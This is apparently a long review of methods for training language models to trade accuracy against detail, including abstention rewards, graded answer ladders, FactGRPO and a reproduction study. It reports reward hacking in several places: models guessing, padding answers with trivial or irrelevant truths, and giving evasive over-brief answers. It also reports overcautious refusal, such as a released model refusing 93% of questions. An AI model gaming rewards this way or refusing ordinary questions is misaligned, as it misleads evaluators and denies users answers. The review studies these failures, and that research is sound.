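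A formal guarantee that limits only errors does not remove this problem. The accuracy guarantee in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* permits answers as vague as "Somebody wrote it", and a developer can set the threshold for Selective Abstraction without measuring information. A developer can still use the guarantee as a constraint and choose the setting that retains the most information while satisfying it, much as the calibrated thresholds maximise utility within a limit on unsupported claims.

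Evaluators also have to weigh retained information against what readers want. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* had a language model compare the usefulness of original and edited answers in 100 pairs, without labels showing which was which. The model rated the edited answer more useful in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model on 25.

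The judge's preference reversed for GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models. The judge chose the original answer in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited one in 3. In many of the 12, the two answers were about equally correct, so the editing had removed detail without correcting anything.

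## Training on short answers

Editing an answer after a model has written it takes extra time and can remove good detail. Developers can instead train the model to choose a suitable level of detail. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A flawed reward can therefore train the model to answer badly. The simplest case is a factual question with one reference answer, often called the gold answer.

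### Right-or-wrong grading

Right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever its best guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains fabrications.

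Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. They expect a newly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds that training with this kind of grading often worsens calibration and produces more wrong answers on other kinds of questions.

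### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = [p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t]/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive if p is greater than t and negative if p is smaller, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that penalty gives a threshold of 2/3.)

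They want evaluators to state the threshold t in each question's instructions. They want this done in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate tests for fabrication. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a small penalty favors a bold model and a large one favors a cautious model. A model that knows the penalty can do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers. Evaluators can check this by changing t and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

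The same reasoning applies to any reward with three outcomes. If a correct answer earns c, abstaining earns a and a wrong answer earns w, answering is better when pc + (1 − p)w > a, which means

p > (a − w)/(c − w)

Two training methods use rewards of this kind. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2, 1 and −1 for the same outcomes.

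| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

KnowRL rewards abstaining, but only the differences between its rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers matter. Subtracting 1 from all three gives 1, 0 and −2, which is the same as a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer. Amatya and colleagues also derive the threshold of 2/3. This threshold covers only that part of KnowRL's reward, which also has a term for using the right format and another for the share of facts in the model's written reasoning that a checker can verify.

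### What models learn from three-way rewards

Wei and colleagues use a training algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under TruthRL's reward, the abstentions score above average and become more likely.

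If more than half of the attempts in a group are correct, the average is above 0 and abstentions become less likely. The share of correct attempts therefore serves as a measure of the model's confidence, so the model never has to state it.

Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
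|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Much as the formula predicts, each rise in the threshold produced more abstentions, fewer errors and fewer correct answers. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1/2 halved the errors and reduced correct answers by less than 4 points. Raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 was less worthwhile, because it removed about six correct answers for every four wrong ones.

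Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best. But they judge the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score this reward maximises. If a wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the model with the threshold of 3/4 would score highest.

The gains carried over to three other sets of questions. Averaged over all four, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell by a similar amount but correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 31.0%, so nearly all of that improvement came from abstaining.

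These results depend on the grader. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. When they trained with a simple rule-based check instead, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A likely reason is that such a check rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes every attempt look riskier than it is.

KnowRL's results are weaker. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 234 to 173 and refusals rose from 61 to 122, while correct answers stayed at 5. The trained model still attempted 178 questions and got under 3% right, although its reward made answering worthwhile only when it was more than 2/3 confident. That threshold describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, and training may leave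 a model answering far too often or refusing too often. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method, some runs collapsed into refusals.

Ren and colleagues also tried scoring refusals at −1, the same as wrong answers, which lowers the threshold to 0. Refusals rose early in training, then fell as the model learned to guess. The researchers call this *reward hacking* (raising a training score without doing what the score was meant to measure), although a threshold of 0 rewards guessing.

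### No place for a correct but coarse answer

A three-way reward has no category for "1879" when the gold answer is "14 March 1879". The grader has to mark it either fully correct or wrong, and both choices cause problems.

The model in the earlier example has a credence of 0.60 in the day and 0.95 in the year. If the grader accepts the year, TruthRL's expected reward is 0.20 for the day and 0.90 for the year, so the model should give the year. As with a reward for truth alone, it should do so even if it is 99% sure of the day.

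If the grader rejects an answer that gives only the year, the model can only name the day or abstain. Under TruthRL's reward it should name the day, with a 40% chance of being wrong. Under KnowRL's it should abstain, because its 60% confidence in the day is below the 2/3 needed to answer. The reader then isn't told the year, even though the model is 95% sure of it.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of the safer "Sometime in autumn", and they call the division of responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". Their analysis covers only the decision whether to answer.

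The gap matters because many of models' errors are only in the detail. Ellinger and Groh asked four models when and where famous people were born and died, then reduced each answer to the year or country and graded it again. Mistral's Ministral 3 3B went from 38% to 75% correct on dates, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B from 61% to 84%, and Google's Gemma 4 31B from 50% to 83%. So around 60% or more of each model's wrong dates had the right year.

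The results for places were different. When Ellinger and Groh reduced answers to the country, only 35% to 40% of the wrong places given by the three smaller models were in the correct country. For Gemma, no such reduction improved the balance between information and error.

### InFact: paying more for finer answers

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, replace the single gold answer with a ladder of correct answers, in which level 1 is the most informative. The reward is

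- 1/√j if the answer matches level j
- 0 if the model abstains
- −1 if the answer matches no level

Correct answers at the first three levels therefore earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58. If the model has credence P in an answer at level j, the expected reward is P(1 + 1/√j) − 1. This is a version of the earlier penalty formula with a penalty of 1. On a ladder of day, year and century, the expected rewards for the model that is 60% sure of the day are 0.20 for the day, 0.62 for the year and 0.58 for the century, so it should give the year. For a model with credences of 0.99 in the day and 0.998 in the year, the expected rewards are 0.98 for the day and 0.70 for the year, so it should give the day.

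Like the GRANOLA score, this reward gives some credit to trivial answers. If "a music label" is on the third level, it is sure to earn 0.58, and naming the label has a higher expected reward only if the model assigns the name a probability above 0.79.

Cohen and colleagues built 3,000 training examples, a third of them from the GRANOLA ladders. The rest are questions with several correct answers, such as which awards Barack Obama has received. For these, the lowest level contains single answers, the next pairs, and so on up to the full list.

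Training has two stages. In the first, *structure tuning*, the model answers each question and its answer determines what it learns next:

1. If the answer is correct but not at the top level, the model trains on an answer from the level above.
2. If the answer is at the top level, the program skips the question.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model trains on a reply such as "I don't know the answer".

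In the second stage, the model learns to prefer answers with a higher reward. Cohen and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. On the smallest model they also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with broadly similar results.

The table gives results on GRANOLA questions that the models had not seen in training.

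| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Informativeness, before | Informativeness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.1 | 56.7 | 37.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3 | 62.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.1 | 74.8 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 | 72.5 | 53.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 60.7 |

Accuracy and informativeness rose for every model. Training only on the top-level answers helped less, bringing Llama 3.1 8B to 71.5 for accuracy and 58.0 for informativeness. Leaving out either stage also gave worse results.

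The informativeness score counts wrong answers as zero, so it rises when a model answers more questions correctly, even if its answers are no more detailed. For the three largest models, the score rose by less than accuracy did, so much of their gain in informativeness may come from more correct answers rather than more detail.

On questions from other datasets, the models mostly learned to abstain. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.9% of Natural Questions correctly and 71.1% wrongly. Afterwards it answered 21.5% correctly and about 13% wrongly, and abstained on about 65%. That is a large improvement if errors are harmful, but the model also gave a quarter fewer correct answers. On TriviaQA, the share of correct answers fell less, from 53.5% to 47.2%.

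The training stages have two weaknesses. A model that gives the wrong day in the right year learns to say "I don't know" instead of giving the year. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can replace partly correct answers with abstentions. A model that correctly gives a coarse answer learns to state a finer one, whether or not it had evidence for the finer answer. Ellinger and Groh cite earlier research suggesting that teaching a model new facts in this way can increase fabrication.

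The method may also reward length. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 mistakes by the trained model. The original model had also been wrong in 84% of these cases, but in 13% the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's. They suspect the trained model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative. Two thirds of the training examples gave higher rewards for longer lists, which could have taught it this.

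### Training on what a model's answers have in common

Ellinger and Groh take the training target from the model's own answers, so the level of detail reflects what that model can reliably produce. Their main dataset covers 1,640 prominent people. For each question about a date or place, they sample 20 answers and find the most specific value that at least 16 of them support. If the samples give different days in 1879, the target is "1879". If at least 16 samples give a usable value but no value has enough support, the target is "I don't know".

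A program then rewrites some of the sampled answers to state the target, and the model trains on the rewritten answers. After training, the model has to generate only one answer per question, whereas DRAG, which combines several samples, needs 20.

The targets differ greatly between models. Gemma's include 1,318 exact days and 53 centuries, while those for the smallest model, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B, include 89 exact days and 728 centuries. "I don't know" makes up more than a fifth of LFM's targets for dates and places but 2% of Gemma's.

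Agreement is hard to measure for questions without dates or places, so Ellinger and Groh use a *recognition test* for these. One GRANOLA ladder gives the author of *The Golden Gate* as "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". The test works as follows:

1. For each level, a program collects 20 wrong answers of the same kind and the same specificity.
2. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer and to each wrong one, averaged over the words.
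3. The level passes only if the correct answer beats all 20 alternatives under three wordings of the question.
4. Starting with the coarsest level, the program moves up the ladder until one fails. The last level to pass becomes the target.

Recognising a name among alternatives is easier than producing it, so a model that passes the test may not be able to give the answer unaided. The test also supplied only 69 to 85 examples per model, which carried 5% of the training weight. For LFM, adding them raised accuracy by 5 points on dates and 11 on places but barely changed the overall score.

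To check that the targets mattered, Ellinger and Groh also trained LFM on its own single answers, rewritten in the same style but with the original level of detail. LFM did slightly worse after this training than before it.

### Where this training helped and where it failed

Ellinger and Groh score a correct answer by its normalised information gain, a wrong answer at −1 and an abstention at 0. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100. "Fixed coarsening" takes the untrained model's answers and reduces any that are more specific than a set level, such as the year, to that level. They chose the level afterwards to give the highest score on the test questions, which makes this baseline hard to beat.

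| Questions | Model | Untrained | Fixed coarsening | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | LFM | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| | Ministral | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| | Qwen | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| | Gemma | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Places | LFM | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| | Ministral | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| | Gemma | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

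Training succeeded most clearly on Ministral's dates. Correct answers rose from 38% to 70%, and wrong ones fell from 61% to about 10%. The average information in its answers, ignoring the penalty, rose slightly from 37.5 to 40.0. The trained model often stopped giving the exact day, but it was right so much more often that readers would learn at least as much overall. It also did better than fixed coarsening, which suggests that it had learned to vary the level of detail from person to person.

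Its score for places also rose, but for a different reason. The scores with and without the penalty imply that the trained model was wrong on only about 6% of these questions and gave no answer to about 62%. Its information score fell from 43.9 to 11.1. The untrained model would have been more useful to a reader who could tolerate some errors.

With no penalty for errors, training lowered the score for places in all four models and for dates in Qwen. The benefit of training in these cases comes entirely from avoiding mistakes, so it depends on the size of the penalty.

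Gemma, the largest model, improved on dates but scored well below fixed coarsening. It was still wrong on about 36% of dates after training. Self-consistent errors may be part of the cause, since all 20 samples gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893.

Requiring more samples to agree might have helped. On Gemma's development questions about dates, the targets themselves scored 26.4 when 16 of 20 samples had to agree and 35.7 when all 20 did, although the second figure covers slightly fewer questions. Ellinger and Groh used one threshold for every model and did not retrain with other thresholds.

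Without any training, Gemma scored 33.0 on places when instructed to give the most specific answer it could reliably give, twice the trained model's score. The same instruction had little effect on Qwen and made Ministral worse on places, so models seem to differ in how well they can follow it.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ellinger and Groh trained each model only once, so another run could give different results. Their confidence intervals support the advantage over fixed coarsening for Ministral's dates and for LFM's and Qwen's places, and the disadvantage for Gemma's dates. The other comparisons with fixed coarsening are inconclusive.

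### Generic answers still win

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on kinds of questions they had not been trained on, such as who wrote a book or who someone married. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, an epic poem by Voltaire, LFM answered Jean Racine before training. Afterward, it replied that a French author wrote the poem.

All four models gave coarser answers more often where the untrained model had been less confident. For Qwen on the GRANOLA questions, the odds of a coarser answer were 11 times higher in the least confident quarter of answers than in the most confident quarter. For LFM on SimpleQA, they were only 1.3 times higher. The link was weakest on TruthfulQA, where it sometimes disappeared after Ellinger and Groh controlled for the length and specificity of the original answers.

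The comparison ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more specific one ranks higher. By this rule, training improved the three smaller models. Gemma got worse, mostly because it replaced abstentions with wrong answers.

Ellinger and Groh also compared each model with a template that answers every question of a given kind with the same empty reply, such as "was written by an author". The next table shows the share of comparisons each side won, followed by the same figures for a system that always answers "I don't know".

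| Trained model | Model beats template | Template beats model | Model beats "I don't know" | "I don't know" beats model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 33.0% | 61.9% | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Ministral | 34.4% | 63.9% | 36.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen | 32.8% | 48.1% | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| Gemma | 31.8% | 63.9% | 36.2% | 61.0% |

Training increased every model's wins over the template, so the models learned to give more correct answers with real content. The template still won more often than it lost, and only Qwen beat constant abstention. Ellinger and Groh warn that their rule favours avoiding errors even when an answer contains almost no information. The template is always correct, so it beats any model that errs or abstains more often than it gives a correct, more specific answer.

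Qwen's accuracy on these questions rose from 20% to 53%, the largest gain of the four. But more than a third of its correct answers were no more specific than the template, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would count answers like "an author" as successes.

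## Training on long answers

A request such as "Tell me about Einstein" has no single reference answer, so developers who train models on long answers usually reward factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by learning which of its claims are reliable, by making fewer claims, or by making claims that are hard to get wrong, and trained models have done all three.

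### Ranking answers by precision

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced FactTune, an early method of this kind, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored each biography with FActScore. For every pair of biographies of the same person, they used the more precise one as the preferred answer in DPO, which trains on such pairs. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower error rate on biographies than Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. A version trained on medical questions had a 40% lower error rate.

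FactTune's answers contained more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than those of the same model before preference training, so it did not improve by saying less. No other method in the comparison improved both counts. A variant that scored each claim by the agreement among 20 sampled answers, instead of using Wikipedia, narrowly missed doing so.

Ranking answers by precision can still train a model to write shorter ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that answers with fewer false statements tend to be shorter, so the preferred answer in a pair is often the shorter one. They therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Training on these pairs raised the precision of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 45.0% to 67.8% and slightly increased its supported claims per answer, from 23.5 to 25.7. Matching the lengths kept the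 answers from getting shorter, but GPT-4o judged them more helpful than the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Training only on familiar facts

Ordinary training for helpfulness pushes models towards unsupported detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues (*FLAME*, 2024) found that this training's rewards often favour longer and more detailed answers, which also contain more false claims. They first tested some alternatives on biographies written by Llama 2 7B.

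| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating answers written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preferring answers written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| Preferring its own more precise answers | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |

Answers written with documents were much more accurate, but training on them made the model less accurate. The model likely learned to write in the same detail without learning the facts behind it.

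FLAME uses the model's own answers as training examples for requests that call for facts, and human answers for other requests. It then trains on two sets of preference pairs, one ranked by precision and one by how well the answer follows the instructions. It discards a precision pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow instructions. On biographies, Llama 2 70B had a FActScore 5.6 points higher with FLAME than with standard training. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the standard model 51.2% of the time, so FLAME did not seem to make the answers less helpful.

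Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, edit human-written training answers to suit what a model knows. They first estimate how uncertain the model is about each claim. For each token, they list the model's likely alternatives and calculate

k = (probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives that have the same meaning or contradict it)

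A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its k values. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the next word, "1879", 0.2 to other years, and 0.2 to words that would start a different kind of statement. Then k is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which leaves out the words that would start a different kind of statement. If every other word in the claim has a k of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.25. This measures doubt about the claim better than the raw token probability does, because it excludes unrelated alternatives.

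Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of the claims as unfamiliar. One method, UNIT-cut, removes these claims and rewrites the answer using the rest. The next table compares training on these edited answers with training on the unedited ones. Truthfulness is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Informativeness is the share of comparisons in which an answer beats one from a fixed baseline model, with ties counting as half.

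| Model and test | Truthfulness, unedited | Truthfulness, UNIT-cut | Informativeness, unedited | Informativeness, UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2 | 70.5 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, topics not on Wikipedia | 73.8 | 88.9 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, topics not on Wikipedia | 80.6 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 45.2 |

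Truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons, across every mixture of training data tested. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for Qwen. The judge was told to ignore truth, so an invented date counted as informative. Part of Llama's drop may therefore come from leaving out false details, which readers are better off without.

Their other method, UNIT-ref, keeps the original answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. The answers did not change significantly in truthfulness or informativeness. To test the lists, Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Random flagging would score 50%, and the models scored between 48.7% and 55.4%, so the lists gave readers little help in finding the errors. Even the best possible threshold on the uncertainty measure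 rarely exceeded 65%.

### FactGRPO's reward

In the methods so far, the training examples stay fixed while the model changes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead score new answers throughout training with the GRPO algorithm, a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. If VeriScore finds T claims in an answer and S of them are supported, the reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

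The precision term, S/(1 + T), is ordinary precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero but also penalises very short answers.

| Answer | Precision | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 claims, all correct | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 claims, all correct | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 30 claims, 24 correct | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 30 claims, all correct | 1.00 | 0.97 |

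Ordinary precision ranks an answer with three claims, all correct, above one with 24 correct claims out of 30, while this term ranks it slightly below. The effect soon fades as the short answer gets longer. An answer with ten claims, all correct, scores 0.91, still above the 0.90 for one with 28 correct claims out of 30.

The term also determines when a model should add a claim. A claim with credence p changes the expected score from S/(T + 1) to (S + p)/(T + 2), which is an improvement if

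p > S/(T + 1)

The threshold is therefore the answer's current score. If an answer has three claims, all correct, the model should add a fourth if it is more than 75% sure of it, whereas ordinary precision would never reward a fourth claim. But if only 12 of an answer's 30 claims are correct, the threshold is 0.39, so the model can gain by adding claims that are probably false.

The detail term, λ log(1 + S), further discourages short answers and lowers the threshold. With natural logarithms, the threshold for the answer with 24 correct claims out of 30 falls from 0.77 to 0.76 if λ is 0.01, and to 0.69 if λ is 0.1. Adding a truism raises both terms because its credence is close to 1.

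The relevance term is meant to stop the model from padding answers with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked about Leon Wildes, the model called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. With μ at 0.1, however, the judge's verdict can add only 0.1 to the score. An answer with thirty correct but irrelevant claims scores 0.97 from precision alone. A relevant answer of the same length needs at least 27 correct claims to beat that, even with the judge's approval.

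### What FactGRPO's terms did in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
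| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the best precision but the worst win rate. It learned to include general statements that were true but less relevant to the question, which raised both its precision and its number of supported claims. A developer who looked only at those two measures would have chosen this model.

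The relevance term raised the win rate above 50%. Adding a large weight on detail then brought back some irrelevant claims, and more unsupported ones. The main published model has a λ of 0, so it doesn't use the detail term. It still made 23% more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones.

In an example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model wrote that the emergency department receives over 170,000 visits a year, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues mark as false. The trained model wrote only that it is one of the busiest in the city, a sensible, less specific replacement. But it also wrote that the hospital, "like many healthcare facilities", played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic, which tells the reader very little.

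These results depend on automatic judgments, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but they counted claims with VeriScore's method in both.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that combines a checklist of facts prepared before training, a general quality score, and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty discourages padding, so other parts of the reward have to discourage answers that are too short.

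### Requiring every claim to be right

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 if the checker finds any. The reward does not depend on the number of claims, so adding filler cannot raise it.

Training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to write trivial or irrelevant truths. Training with the all-or-nothing reward left the score almost unchanged at 53.9. In biographies, it reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. About 16 of the 16.4 lost claims were therefore incorrect, so a shorter answer need not be less informative.

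The reward itself strongly favors saying less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a model has an 86% chance of getting three claims right but only a 46% chance of getting 15 right. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns a reward of 1. A separate penalty counters this incentive. It equals β times the KL divergence between the trained model's output probabilities and the original model's. In one test with β at 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling β prevented this. Getting the right amount of detail thus depends on the original model's habits, and a model that was already too vague would have little incentive to say more.

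Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar reward without the KL penalty. An answer earns 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. They subtract up to 0.2 for formatting errors. For low information density, they subtract 0.2 if the answer is bare but sufficient, 0.1 if it has some extra information, and nothing if it is rich.

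In many cases, this density penalty is too small to offset the added risk of error from making more claims. For the model that is 95% sure of each claim, an answer with three claims has an expected score of 0.66 after the full penalty, while an answer with 15 claims has an expected score of 0.46 with no penalty.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, and both gave shorter answers afterward. The next table shows the estimated number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct. FACTS Grounding asks questions about a supplied document.

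| Test | Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | MiMo | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| | Qwen | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Biographies | MiMo | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| | Qwen | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | MiMo | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| | Qwen | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Qwen's biographies clearly improved, with more correct claims and far fewer incorrect ones. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo's answers lost about 7 correct claims each, while fewer than 2 incorrect ones were removed. Some of the lost claims may have been unnecessary, but these answers had few errors and a lot of correct information to begin with.

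The share of entirely correct biographies rose from 5% to 44% for Qwen, partly because this measure counts a refusal as correct and the trained model refused about 30% of the requests.

Wang and colleagues call these overly brief answers an evasive strategy, and they tested two other ways to discourage it:

- **Winning against the old model.** A judge compares the new answer with one from the model before training and gives a reward of 1 if the new answer has the higher information density. The judge's instructions are to ignore accuracy.
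- **Matching the old model's claim count.** The reward is the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the old one, up to a maximum of 1.

The comparison with the old model did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect the judge preferred the new answers anyway because the old ones contained so many errors. If so, the judge was considering accuracy, and the reward no longer encouraged the model to add information.

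The ratio made answers longer late in training, but it led to the lowest accuracy of the three remedies on all three tests. This is unsurprising, because the ratio counts false claims in both answers. Before training, MiMo made 19.7 claims per biography, about 16 of them false. The trained model would have to add another claim for every false one it had learned to leave out to earn the full reward.

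Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that were supported, instead of requiring every claim to be right. This made little difference, so the advantage that Chen, Asai and colleagues found for an all-or-nothing reward may depend on other details, such as the KL penalty.

### Rebuilding five methods

The published gains are hard to compare because each paper chose its own models, questions and scores. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods to check the gains. The methods were FLAME, FactGRPO, KnowRL, FactAlign and FAITH. KnowRL gives credit for abstaining. FactAlign trains on whole answers and individual sentences labelled as desirable or undesirable. FAITH estimates whether a model knows the answer to a question, adds the estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model for responding in line with it.

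They first tried to follow each paper's own procedure. None of the five sets of results reproduced in full.

| Method | Result | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in FActScore over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after training | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
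| KnowRL | Accuracy on SimpleQA, excluding refusals | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FLAME's accuracy gain was real but smaller, and the claim that it did not reduce helpfulness did not hold up. The released FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from, but retraining a smaller model without part of the original data made that model worse.

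KnowRL's result reproduced only because its score leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% for the original, and gave two correct answers instead of nine. Because the score counts only the 35 questions the released model attempted, those two answers gave it 5.7%, nearly triple the original's score.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested all five versions on the same questions. The table gives the results for biographies. In the last two columns, a supported claim counts only if a language model also judges it relevant. As before, F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims.

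| Training | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
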